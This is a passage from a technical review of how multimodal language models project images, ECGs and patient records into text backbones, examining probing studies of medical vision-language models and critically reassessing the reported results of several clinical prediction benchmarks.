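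Models that write out their reasoning before they answer complicate this, because the logits of "Yes" and "No" then depend on the reasoning the model happened to generate. Running the model several times and averaging the risks addresses this but takes more compute. Some commercial interfaces return only text, without scores. The user can then ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the question many times and count the answers, but counting is crude for rare outcomes. If the model answers "Yes" 2% of the time, about 13% of runs of 100 answers will contain no "Yes".

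## Measurements inside the models: what survives projection

A projector gives image vectors the length that the text backbone needs, but the resulting vectors could still be unlike anything the backbone learned to process, or they could lose the detail that distinguishes a sick patient from a healthy one. Several groups have looked for both problems in open models, where researchers can read the vectors passed between layers.

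### Neighbours before and after projection

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues checked whether similar images stay similar after projection. For an image x, they found the k images with the closest encoder vectors, projected all the images, and found the k closest again. The overlap ratio is the share of neighbours on both lists:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

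On three collections of general images, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of each image's nearest neighbours after projection. LLaVA's best result was 61.6%, with k = 100. The paper summarises this as a change of 40 to 60%. Qwen2.5-VL lost almost 90% of the neighbours.

To see whether this did any harm, the team used photographs of 200 bird species. Recall at 5 measures how often the five photographs closest to a given photograph include one of the same species.

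| Model | Neighbours kept (k = 100) | Recall at 5 before projection | Recall at 5 after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Recall fell by about a fifth for LLaVA and Idefics2 but more than doubled for Qwen2.5-VL, which had reordered nearly everything. Li and colleagues suspect the difference arose because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

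A projector can change which X-rays are nearest neighbours without losing information. Suppose two numbers describe each X-ray, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2). B is A's nearest neighbour. A projector that multiplies the first number by 5 moves B to (5, 0), which makes C the nearest. Dividing the first number by 5 restores the original values.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure information loss directly by training a separate network to recover the encoder's vectors from the projected ones, using everyday photographs. The average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. They had standardised the vectors, so if these errors are averages per number, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. In that case, the network recovered almost nothing for Qwen2.5-VL, which is hard to reconcile with that model's improved retrieval. Li and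 colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the projector lost the information or their network failed to learn to recover it.

Comparisons within one model are more informative. LLaVA's captions scored 74.0 for similarity to human captions on the quarter of images reconstructed worst from its vectors, and 87.0 on the quarter reconstructed best. For Idefics2 the scores were 40.8 and 66.1. On a set of photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA also answered questions less accurately when the reconstruction errors fell on patches containing the answer. Asked for the fifth number in one picture, it answered "18" instead of 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten worst reconstructed. These are only correlations, since a blurry or cluttered photograph may be hard both to reconstruct and to describe.

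Similar evidence comes from chest X-rays, although the study compared encoders with each other and involved no projector. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public image models. On average, two models shared only 9.1% of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours, and an untrained network with random weights shared 3.6% with them. Yet when the team fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, classifiers for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their AUROC on the new model. The neighbours depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the findings, so a projector could scramble them without making diagnosis much less accurate.

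### The hypothesis that image and text models converge

It is surprising that a small projector works at all, since the encoder and the text backbone are usually trained separately on different data. One possible explanation is that the two already represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. To test this, they gave pictures to an image model and the matching captions to a language model, then measured how many nearest neighbours the two had in common, which is similar to the overlap ratio above.

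*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weakens the evidence that models' representations converge. It shows that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs many times and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained.

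That agreement may be coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so the collection may have held few other vehicles for a picture of a car to be close to. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the share of the ten nearest neighbours common to both models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a large collection, the image model places a car closest to others in the same pose, while the language model places its caption closest to captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

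Shared broad categories would fit the earlier result that a projector computed only from averages and spreads does nearly as well as a trained one. They would not help much with medicine. The representations of a chest X-ray and a sentence about chests might well correspond without much training, but the models' representations do not match by themselves on details like the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

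### Do projected vectors resemble words?

In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA-style model with the language model Qwen2.5-3B and compared each projected image vector with every word embedding in the language model. The closest embeddings were for unrelated strings such as "_DM" and "_status", with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means that the vectors point the same way). At the last layer, however, the words that the model scored highest for the image positions often fitted the image, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat. Kim and colleagues conclude that the language model gradually translates the image into text.

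The word comparison covers one model and a few pictures, and the team chose two of the top three words by hand. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The team trained a version in which image vectors could not take in information from each other inside the language model. Its average on vision-centred benchmarks dropped from 39.3 to 24.9, and with a larger model the average dropped from 45.0 to 40.8. So the language model continues to process the image after the encoder.

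Krojer and colleagues argue that image vectors should not be compared with the lookup table, because it holds each token's vector before context changes it. A few layers later, the vector for "stories" in "building with many stories" differs from its vector in a sentence about books. Their method, LatentLens, runs about three million captions through the language model and stores the token vectors at eight layers. It then finds the stored vectors closest to a given image vector. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words described the image patch.

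Across 15 models and all layers studied, LatentLens made 68% of the image vectors interpretable. Comparing the vectors with the lookup table gave 32%, and reading out the words that the model would score highest gave 24%. The judge was generous, since it also accepted words that were only conceptually related to the patch or that described something elsewhere in the picture. It agreed substantially with human raters on 1,020 cases.

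The two studies have largely consistent results but interpret them differently. When Krojer and colleagues used the lookup table on models built on Qwen2, fewer than 20% of the vectors were interpretable, which is largely what Kim and colleagues saw in a close relative of those models. The same method gave 34 to 62% for models built on OLMo, another language model. The studies disagree on whether a poor match with the lookup table means that the vector is meaningless to the backbone. LatentLens has the better argument, because the layers never need an image vector to equal a dictionary entry.

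LatentLens also found that image vectors at the first layer resembled text vectors from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, more than text vectors from the first layer. A likely reason is that the early layers of a language model mainly assemble pieces of words into meanings (the word "belfry" may arrive as "b", "elf" and "ry"), whereas an image encoder has already done the equivalent work on its patches.

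This may also explain a result that seems to contradict it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a frozen encoder to a frozen 26-layer model, Gemma 2. They examined each layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on text from that layer to rebuild vectors from a small number of recognisable features. Image vectors fitted the text features well only from about layer 18. But the layer 2 autoencoder was trained only on text at layer 2, so if an image vector there resembles text from layer 16, the autoencoder will rebuild it badly even though the vector may still be meaningful.

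A third method also points to early alignment. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, a 2026 paper, starts from the vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" and adjusts an image until the image's vector matches it. In Gemma 3, more than half of the images made this way at the first layer showed recognisable features of animals, activities or seasons.

The percentages depend on technical choices. On two larger ready-made models, LatentLens scored only 33 to 35%. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced such drops to a few stored vectors that were the nearest neighbour of most patches, whatever the picture. Rescaling the vectors corrected this and raised the score to roughly 50 to 80%. The study used general pictures and captions, and it did not examine whether interpretable vectors lead to better answers. An X-ray patch whose closest word is "lung" would count as interpretable,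 but the word does not help determine whether the lung is diseased.

### Following a diagnosis through 14 medical models

The most thorough medical study begins with an awkward observation. Open medical language models tend to classify images worse than ordinary networks, which are much smaller and have seen far less data. To find out where the performance goes missing, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, took 14 such models from six families, including MedGemma, Lingshu and Hulu-Med, with 2 to 35 billion weights. They used three public collections:

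- 780 breast ultrasound images, labelled normal, benign or malignant
- 746 CT images with or without COVID-19
- 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, with or without pneumonia

They fine-tuned each model on each collection, using LoRA with rank 8, and compared the results with 23 ordinary image classifiers, such as convolutional networks. On all three collections the medical language models struggled to reach even the average performance of the ordinary classifiers. The gap was widest on the chest X-rays.

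A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a known label from the numbers at one point inside a model, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If a probe on layer 12 can tell pneumonia from healthy lungs, the numbers at layer 12 contain information about pneumonia in a form the probe can use. Zhu and colleagues attached a two-layer probe to every layer of the encoder, the projector and the text backbone, and compared the probes' predictions with the model's final answers.

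In the encoder, probe accuracy on the ultrasound and CT images usually rose through the early layers and then levelled off. On the chest X-rays, it sometimes fell steadily with depth. The projector barely changed probe accuracy. Depending on the model, accuracy in the text backbone stayed flat, declined slowly, or dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered. The accuracy of the final answer rarely equalled that of the probe on the last layer. It was sometimes lower and occasionally higher.

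From these patterns the paper derives four failure modes:

- **Quality limitation in visual representation.** The encoder never picks up the features that matter for the diagnosis, and later parts cannot restore them.
- **Fidelity loss in connector projection.** The projector (or connector) discards fine detail.
- **Comprehension deficit in the language model.** The text backbone does not interpret the image vectors in a medically useful way.
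- **Misalignment of semantic mapping.** The last layer contains the right information, but the model writes the wrong answer.

The evidence for these is uneven, and it is weakest for the projector. Zhu and colleagues write that the projector "largely preserves the discriminative capability" of the encoder's output, which is difficult to reconcile with listing it as a failure. Their summary table could also mislead a quick reader. It gives each part of a model a "feature health score":

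$$\text{score} = P_{\text{end}}\left(1+\ln\frac{P_{\text{end}}}{\sqrt{P_{\text{start}}\,P_{\text{min}}}}\right)\exp\left(-0.2\,\frac{\sum_i |P_{i+1}-P_i|}{P_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

P is the probe's accuracy at the first, the worst and the last layer of that part, and the sum adds up the changes from each layer to the next. On the ultrasound images, the average score is 104.8 for the encoder and 85.0 for the projector. Most of this 20-point gap comes from the formula, which gives higher scores when accuracy improves between the first and last layers. An encoder starts from pixels, so it has far more room to improve than a projector with a couple of layers. MedGemma 1.5's projector scores 88.0 and its encoder 109.5, although the probe on the encoder's last layer was only 86.0% accurate.

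The evidence against the encoder is much stronger. Zhu and colleagues removed the encoders from two of the models and fine-tuned the encoders alone as ordinary classifiers. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | What the team trained | Breast ultrasound | COVID-19 CT | Children's chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShizhenGPT-7B | Whole model, answering in text | 86.0 | 81.3 | 73.7 |
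| ShizhenGPT-7B | Probe on the encoder's output | 84.7 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| ShizhenGPT-7B | Encoder alone, as a classifier | 89.3 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Whole model, answering in text | 89.3 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Probe on the encoder's output | 86.0 | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Encoder alone, as a classifier | 93.3 | 89.1 | 85.2 |

On the chest X-rays, each encoder scored about 15 points higher by itself than as part of the whole model. The images therefore contained the information and the encoder could learn to extract it, but fine-tuning the whole model to write the right word did not teach the encoder to do so. The whole model was about as accurate as the probe on its encoder, so the text backbone neither lost nor added much. In two other tests, letting fine-tuning change the encoder inside the whole model made almost no difference (−0.38 and +0.27 points on average).

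A plausible mechanism for the comprehension deficit is that each row in a text backbone can take in information only from the rows before it. The image usually comes before the question, so the image rows are the same whether the question is about pneumonia or a broken rib. Only later rows can combine the image and the question. For two sizes of Lingshu, the team compared a probe on the averaged image rows with one on the last input row, where the answer begins. The last-row probe did worse in the early layers and caught up in the middle and deep layers, but the quality of the image rows limited how well it could do.

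All the study's ultrasound accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of about 150 images. At 86% accuracy that gives a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a model at 84% and one at 89% may be equally good. This uncertainty also affects the paper's claim that medical training hardly helps. Averaged over the three collections, the changes in accuracy from the general models to the five medical models built on them were 1.4, 1.3, 0.6, −1.7 and 1.2 points, which is consistent with either no benefit or a small one. The 15-point gap on chest X-rays is too large to explain this way, but the study used a light form of fine-tuning (rank 8), and a heavier one might have closed some of the gap.

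### Information that is present but not used

A probe measures whether information is present in a usable form, so a higher score at a later stage does not mean that a model has gained information about the patient. In *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026), a linear probe for findings on CT scans had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.447 on the raw slice features and 0.495 after the visual encoder. The encoder's only input was those features, so it must have rearranged them into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

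A good probe score also doesn't establish that the model uses the information when it answers. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) showed five open models 432 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion weights each, detected none of the pneumothoraces. Yet linear probes on their last layers separated these X-rays from 432 without a pneumothorax, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.72, respectively. Lingshu, a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, detected 86%, and its probe reached 0.85.

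Kale and Bajwa describe the finding as "suppressed at the output". The probe results don't fully support this, because the signal was also weaker in the failing models than in Lingshu. Part of the failure comes from the decision threshold. On another collection, Qwen2.5-VL gave "Yes" an average probability of 2.6% relative to "No" on X-rays with a pneumothorax. Ranking all the X-rays by this probability still gave an AUROC of 0.586, so the model tended to give slightly higher scores to patients with a pneumothorax even though it always answered "No". A much larger 72-billion-weight version detected only 4% of the pneumothoraces.

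Similar failures occur outside medicine. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined counting questions about pictures that contradict what is usual, such as a dog with five legs. When two Qwen models gave the usual number, a probe at a middle layer had assigned a probability above 50% to the correct number in 49.8% of cases for the model with 3 billion weights and 62.5% for the one with 7 billion. Later layers then favoured the usual answer.

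*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) attributes errors in medical question answering much more to the step from representation to answer than Zhu and colleagues do. The team trained linear probes on three sets of questions about medical images. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters answered 57.1% correctly when prompted, while the probe answered 79.5% correctly. The newer Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters scored 73.4% when prompted and 84.6% with the probe. But each probe was trained on up to 1,000 labelled questions, and the prompted models had seen none. When the team fine-tuned two models on the same questions, the probe led by 5 points on one set, 11 on another and none on the third.

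The two studies mostly differ in what they compare. Prompting a model without fine-tuning leaves a lot of information unused, and fine-tuning recovers some or all of it. The remaining gap is the one Zhu and colleagues measured between the whole model and an encoder trained directly on the diagnosis. For clinical prediction, this favours fine-tuning on patient outcomes over prompting and suggests checking a fine-tuned model against its own encoder.

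Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ran a control that every probing study should include. They replaced the images with black ones and retrained the probes. For Llama 3.2, accuracy on one set fell from 82.4% to 67.2%, and on another from 76.0% to 68.4%. Most of these questions had only two possible answers, so much of what the probes had learned came from the wording of the questions. (A model that answers confidently about an image it never received produces a mirage, which is a problem of the model's answers and not of its probes.)

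A probe can also pick up the wrong thing in a real image. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air, and many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in the second collection that Kale and Bajwa used show such a tube. Lingshu's probe had partly learned to recognise this treatment, so its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.60 when they kept only the 92 positive X-rays without a tube. A probe for death in hospital would have the same problem, because a breathing tube is visible on a chest X-ray and the patients who have one are among the sickest.

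## Retrospective studies that project images and signals

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain information about a finding on an image, but this doesn't show that the model can predict what happens to the patient. Researchers usually test prediction retrospectively. They take old hospital records, pick a cut-off such as 90 minutes after arrival, give the model only the data recorded before then, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. These studies cost little and can cover a hundred thousand visits.

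### HeLM and other frozen backbones

HeLM, from Google, is an early example and now mostly of historical interest. In *Multimodal LLMs for health grounded in individual-specific data*, Belyaeva, Cosentino and colleagues (2023) froze a language model with 62 billion parameters and trained small encoders to turn each modality into six vectors of the same length as the model's word embeddings. They used data only from UK Biobank volunteers of European ancestry.

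The first modality was a table of 14 values, including age, body mass index, cholesterol, smoking and sleep habits. HeLM received them both as text and as six vectors. The team trained one HeLM on seven conditions, with 10,000 people for each, and compared it with logistic regression and XGBoost models trained separately for every condition. These are some of the AUROCs on 3,000 other people:

| Outcome | HeLM | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
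|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Diabetes | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| High blood pressure | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The estimates are quite uncertain. For death, the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.68 to 0.75 for HeLM and 0.64 to 0.72 for logistic regression. Belyaeva and colleagues counted HeLM as better on death, high blood pressure and heart attack, and as level on the other four conditions. HeLM and logistic regression also ranked people similarly, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.87. The team suspects that the language model mostly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which does not require 62 billion parameters.

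Projecting the table seemed to work better than writing it out as text. When the language model received the 14 values only as text, preceded by a few trained vectors (a soft prompt), its AUPRC for diabetes was 0.17, compared with 0.27 for HeLM. But the soft prompt was trained on 1,000 people and HeLM on 10,000 per condition, so some of the difference may come from the extra data.

For asthma, the eighth condition, the team added the lung-function curve, which records how fast a person breathes out. The AUROC was 0.75 with the curve and 0.49 without it. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the 0.49 came from the soft-prompt version, which did no better than guessing. The network that encoded the curves had also already learned to detect asthma and chronic obstructive lung disease in earlier work. A simple linear model given this network's 128 outputs and the table, without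 a language model, did about as well as HeLM. So the improvement came from the curve and its encoder, and the language model preserved it.

HeLM could make predictions for conditions outside its training, which a separate logistic regression cannot do. On four of five such conditions, its AUROC was close to that of logistic regression models trained on them, at 0.71 against 0.72 for cataract and 0.68 against 0.67 for pneumonia. Both become more common with age, so HeLM might have needed only to identify people who were old and unwell. On hay fever and eczema, its AUROC was 0.47, against 0.57 for logistic regression.

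The team hoped that one model could estimate a risk and then discuss it, but the tuning damaged the asthma version's ability to converse. When the team asked it to recommend exercise, it gave answers like "Swimming. The answer: no."

A smaller system of the same kind, described in *Towards Holistic Disease Risk Prediction using Small Language Models* (Björkdahl, Pauli and colleagues, 2024), did much worse. It connected six sources from MIMIC-IV, including X-rays, laboratory values and radiology notes, to a frozen Gemma-2B or Phi-3-mini. Only the projectors were trained, on 12 tasks at once. For death within 48 hours, the jointly trained language models had a precision of 0.03 to 0.05, while an XGBoost model built for that task had a precision of 0.248 and a recall of 0.481. Picking records at random would give a precision of 0.025, since 2.5% were positive. The results on chest findings look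 better, for example a precision of about 0.94 for fractures, but 95% of the records with a fracture label were positive, so flagging all of them would give 0.95.

### UniPACT and its half-point margin

UniPACT, a newer design, projects the electrocardiogram (ECG) and writes 13 values out as text. It was tested on MDS-ED, a benchmark that Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024) built from MIMIC-IV in *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*. The benchmark covers 71,098 adults who had an ECG within 90 minutes of reaching the emergency department. The inputs are that ECG and 470 values from the same 90 minutes. The outcomes are 1,428 discharge diagnoses and 15 others: six emergencies within 24 hours (such as cardiac arrest or mechanical ventilation), two measures of intensive care admission, and death over seven periods of up to a year.

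The baseline is a fusion model by the same team. One network processes the tracing, a small one processes the table, and a final part combines their outputs. The team trained it once for the diagnoses and once for the other 15 outcomes.

Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.8937 for UniPACT and 0.8890 for the fusion model, a difference of about 0.005. Each figure is the unweighted average of four group averages, so the two intensive care outcomes together count as much as the 1,428 diagnoses. UniPACT's AUROC was higher by 0.014 on diagnoses, 0.005 on emergencies and 0.001 on death, and lower by 0.001 on intensive care.

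UniPACT's overall lead of half a point could be partly luck. The paper reports no repeated runs, and a later system on the same benchmark and backbone varied by 0.32 points between training runs. The paper's "±3.63" is the spread among the four group averages and doesn't measure the uncertainty of the result. The lead on diagnoses is probably real, since it averages over so many outcomes. Tang and colleagues also count the outcomes on which the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.80, and UniPACT leads by 883 to 623. This count exaggerates the difference, because many diagnoses lie near the threshold and a small improvement pushes them over it.

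In UniPACT's favour, it used 13 values to get this result, while the fusion model had 470, including laboratory results. The next table compares the two systems by input. For the 15 other outcomes, UniPACT's figures are its group averages, weighted by the number of outcomes in each group. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues average their figures the same way.

| Input | Diagnoses, MDS-ED models | Diagnoses, UniPACT | Other 15 outcomes, MDS-ED models | Other 15 outcomes, UniPACT |
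|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 0.747 | 0.700 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Tracing alone | 0.768 | 0.661 | 0.857 | 0.767 |
| Both | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

With the tracing alone, UniPACT is nine to eleven points worse than the specialised network, which fits the finding that medical image encoders classify better by themselves than inside a language model. With both inputs, it catches up. It's hard to say why, but the two columns of single-modality results are not equally trustworthy. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues optimised a network for tracings, whereas Tang and colleagues included the single-modality versions of UniPACT only as ablations and may have put less effort into them. If so, the 8.5 points that UniPACT gains from the tracing overstate the tracing's value.

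#### Training on all outcomes together

Tang and colleagues attribute part of the result to training one model on all four groups of outcomes. Separate models for each group had an average AUROC of 0.866, and the shared model averaged 0.894. Nearly four-fifths of this gain comes from intensive care admission, where the AUROC was 0.819 for the separate model and 0.905 for the shared one. On the other three groups, the shared model changed the AUROC by −0.2, +1.0 and +1.6 points.

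The separate intensive care model looks like a failed run, since it scored almost nine points below the fusion baseline and slightly below the version of UniPACT that had no tracing (0.826). It also had the least varied training, because its group has only two outcomes. Sharing seems to have done no harm on this benchmark and may have helped a little.

#### Taking the tracing away

Tang and colleagues report the AUROC with one part of the input removed at a time. It is 0.771 without the vital signs and 0.534, barely better than chance, without the tracing. They describe the overall pattern as "graceful degradation rather than catastrophic failure" and do not discuss the result without the tracing, which deserves more attention. However, the version trained on the record alone reached 0.808, so the 13 values contain a lot of information about the outcomes.

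The 0.534 row almost certainly shows the model trained with both inputs and then tested without the tracing. A model retrained without tracings would match the 0.808, because the two experiments would be the same. The table's heading for this block is also "performance when component is removed", and the text describes a test with parts of the data absent. The paper doesn't explain how the team removed the tracing, and replacing it with zeros could have a different effect from leaving the space empty.

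Every patient in the benchmark has a tracing, so unless the team hid some during training, UniPACT never had to learn to cope without one. A hospital that used it for a patient without a tracing would get nearly worthless predictions, from a record that can support decent ones. (Why a model comes to depend on one input and neglect another is a separate problem.)

The rest of the block is odd too. Removing the whole record gives 0.780, which is better than removing only the vital signs. It is also better than the 0.731 of the version trained on tracings alone, though a model that loses an input at test time should not beat one trained without it. Perhaps the tracing-only version was badly trained, or the removal left part of the record in place. Either way, these rows show a serious weakness but do not measure it precisely.

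#### GPT-5 and Gemini

UniPACT also beat two commercial models, GPT-5 (0.665) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.694). Those models received a written description of the tracing instead of the signal, and had no fine-tuning or examples. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. They tested the commercial models on 20,000 cases from 400 of the outcomes, but the same table reports UniPACT's scores on all 1,443. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. The comparison supports fine-tuning on outcomes over asking a general model, but it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the raw signal.

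### The same benchmark with more inputs

A follow-up that shares an author and a backbone with UniPACT gives the best evidence on what the language model contributes. Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, describe PRISM, which projects almost everything. It turns each numerical value x_j among the 470 into a vector of 192 numbers:

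$$t_j = x_j w_j + b_j$$

PRISM learns w_j and b_j separately for each variable, so the vector for a potassium of 4.1 is always close to the vector for 4.2. A small transformer condenses all these vectors into one, which a projector turns into eight vectors for MedGemma-4B. The current tracing also gets eight vectors, as do any tracings from the previous 96 hours. The last two groups of eight describe similar patients from the training data. PRISM finds the three patients with the most similar records and the three with the most similar tracings, then averages the embeddings within each group, without passing on the patients' outcomes.

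PRISM's AUROC is 0.909, compared with 0.8937 for UniPACT, but PRISM also uses data from the 96 hours before arrival, which the earlier systems did not have. When Shafiq and colleagues retrained it without that data, its AUROC was 0.8895. The fusion model, which contains no language model, has an AUROC of 0.8889, so three quite different architectures score within 0.005 of each other when limited to the same 90 minutes. The extra data raised PRISM's AUROC by about 0.02, four times the difference between UniPACT and the fusion model.

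Another comparison, by Shafiq and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They gave their own small fusion network the same five inputs as PRISM, and it reached only 0.765, 14 points below PRISM. This small network must be a poor one, since the MDS-ED fusion model scored 0.889 with less data. Shafiq and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

The ablations of PRISM are more useful. Each is a single run, against a variation of 0.32 points between runs of the full model.

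| Change to PRISM | Effect on AUROC, in points |
|---|---|
| Language model frozen, no LoRA | −8.75 |
| The 470 values written out as text | −3.66 |
| Encoder for the 470 values removed | −2.20 |
| Data from before arrival removed | −1.97 |
| Current tracing removed | −1.61 |
| Earlier tracings removed | −1.22 |
| Similar patients replaced with random ones | −0.97 |

Freezing the language model hurt performance by far the most, which may partly explain why the system by Björkdahl and colleagues, which had frozen backbones, performed so badly.

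Writing the values out as text gave worse results than leaving them out, with a short text summary of the patient in the prompt in both cases. Adding useful information shouldn't make results worse, so the long version was probably harder to train on. It used about 4,000 tokens per patient instead of eight vectors, and it raised the time for the whole test from four hours to 24. Shafiq and colleagues treat this as a practical comparison and do not claim that projection is better in principle. Text has done well elsewhere. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for intensive care deaths with measurements and notes written as text, against 0.90 for a fusion model.

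The tracing added 8.5 points in UniPACT but only 1.6 in PRISM. In UniPACT, it had to make up for missing laboratory results. In PRISM, 470 values and the earlier tracings already provide some of the same information, and the search for patients with similar tracings still uses the current tracing when the ablation removes it from the prompt. How much a modality adds therefore depends on what other information the model has.

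Earlier tracings added 1.2 points even though 89.3% of the visits had none in the previous 96 hours. For these visits PRISM inserts a fixed "no history" vector, so the model can also use the absence of an earlier tracing.

The similar patients added about a point on average, but very unevenly. PRISM beat its random-neighbour version on 701 outcomes and lost on 633.

Shafiq and colleagues also tested PRISM on emergency visits at Stanford. It scored 0.784 without retraining and 0.861 after fine-tuning on Stanford's data, compared with 0.823 for gradient-boosted trees trained on the same data. Most of the fine-tuned model's advantage came from predicting diagnoses (0.845 against 0.701). The two were level on predicting death (0.948 and 0.947), and the trees were slightly better at predicting intensive care admission. Stanford's tracings had only one lead, which the team copied into all 12 channels,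 so the untuned model was also tested on a kind of signal it had never been trained on.

### CT scans for clots in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Doctors diagnose it with a CT scan, which might also help predict whether the patient will survive. *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (Xue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, without fine-tuning, on INSPECT, a collection of 23,248 such scans with patient records. The models received a question, a patient's data and sometimes four solved examples, and had to answer yes or no with a confidence score.

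The best model was Gemma 4 E4B, from Google. These are its AUROCs without examples, averaged over the periods tested for each outcome:

| Outcome | Scan alone | Record alone | Scan and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot present now | 0.496 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| Death within 1, 6 or 12 months | 0.500 | 0.686 | 0.724 |
| Readmission within 1, 6 or 12 months | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.559 |
| Pulmonary hypertension within 12 months | 0.500 | 0.684 | 0.695 |

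A score of exactly 0.500 usually means that the model gave every patient the same answer, since tied pairs count as half. Gemma evidently did this when predicting death from the scan alone, answering "no" for every patient, which was correct for the 90% who survived. Qwen3.5 and MedGemma 1.5 scored at or near 0.5 in every setting, with or without the record.

Adding the scan to the record raised the AUROC for death from 0.686 to 0.724. With four examples the gain was smaller, from 0.700 to 0.724. The scan may have helped a little, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, and with roughly 300 deaths per period in the test set, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction.

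A fusion study suggests that the scan contains prognostic information that Gemma could not use. In *Fusion is not one-size-fits-all*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each slice of a scan through a frozen medical image encoder, averaged the results into 1,024 numbers and trained a small network to predict survival. For death after an embolism, the scan alone gave an AUROC of 0.837 at the team's own institution and 0.710 on patients from INSPECT. The record alone gave 0.775 and 0.641, and the best combination of the two gave 0.862 and 0.743. The paper's discussion describes the record as more informative for these deaths, but the scan had the higher AUROC in both groups. Zhang and colleagues included only patients with a confirmed clot, whereas Xue and colleagues included everyone scanned, so the two studies' AUROCs are not directly comparable. Still, an AUROC of 0.710 from the scan alone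 clearly shows that it contains some prognostic information.

The two studies differ in training and in how they handled the images. Xue and colleagues selected some slices from each scan, shrank them and arranged them in one flat picture, because their models accept only two-dimensional images. Much of a small clot could be lost in that process. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may underestimate the performance of specialised three-dimensional models.

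The score of 0.958 for detecting a clot from the record alone is suspicious, because doctors order the scan when symptoms and blood tests are not enough to tell whether there is a clot. The team used only entries dated before the scan, but hospital systems sometimes date a diagnosis code to the start of the visit, even if a coder assigned it weeks later. If this happened here, the record already contained the diagnosis, which would make the records look more useful relative to the scans than they are.

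### When more modalities lower the score

For comparison, Liu, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs*, used a different kind of model. It has the architecture of a small language model, but its vocabulary consists of medical events such as diagnoses, drugs and measurements, and it was trained on MIMIC-IV to predict a patient's next event. To estimate the risk of death in intensive care, it generates 20 possible futures for the patient and counts how many end in death.

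The team connected frozen encoders for X-rays, tracings and notes through gated cross-attention, as in Flamingo, and excluded any data recorded after the event being predicted.

| Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Events alone | 0.865 | 0.456 |
| Events and chest X-rays | 0.862 | 0.447 |
| Events and heart tracings | 0.870 | 0.426 |
| Events and notes | 0.875 | 0.460 |
| Events and all three | 0.846 | 0.433 |

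Each figure is for the better of two encoders. With the weaker X-ray encoder, the AUROC dropped to 0.851. Using all three modalities together gave worse results than using none of them.

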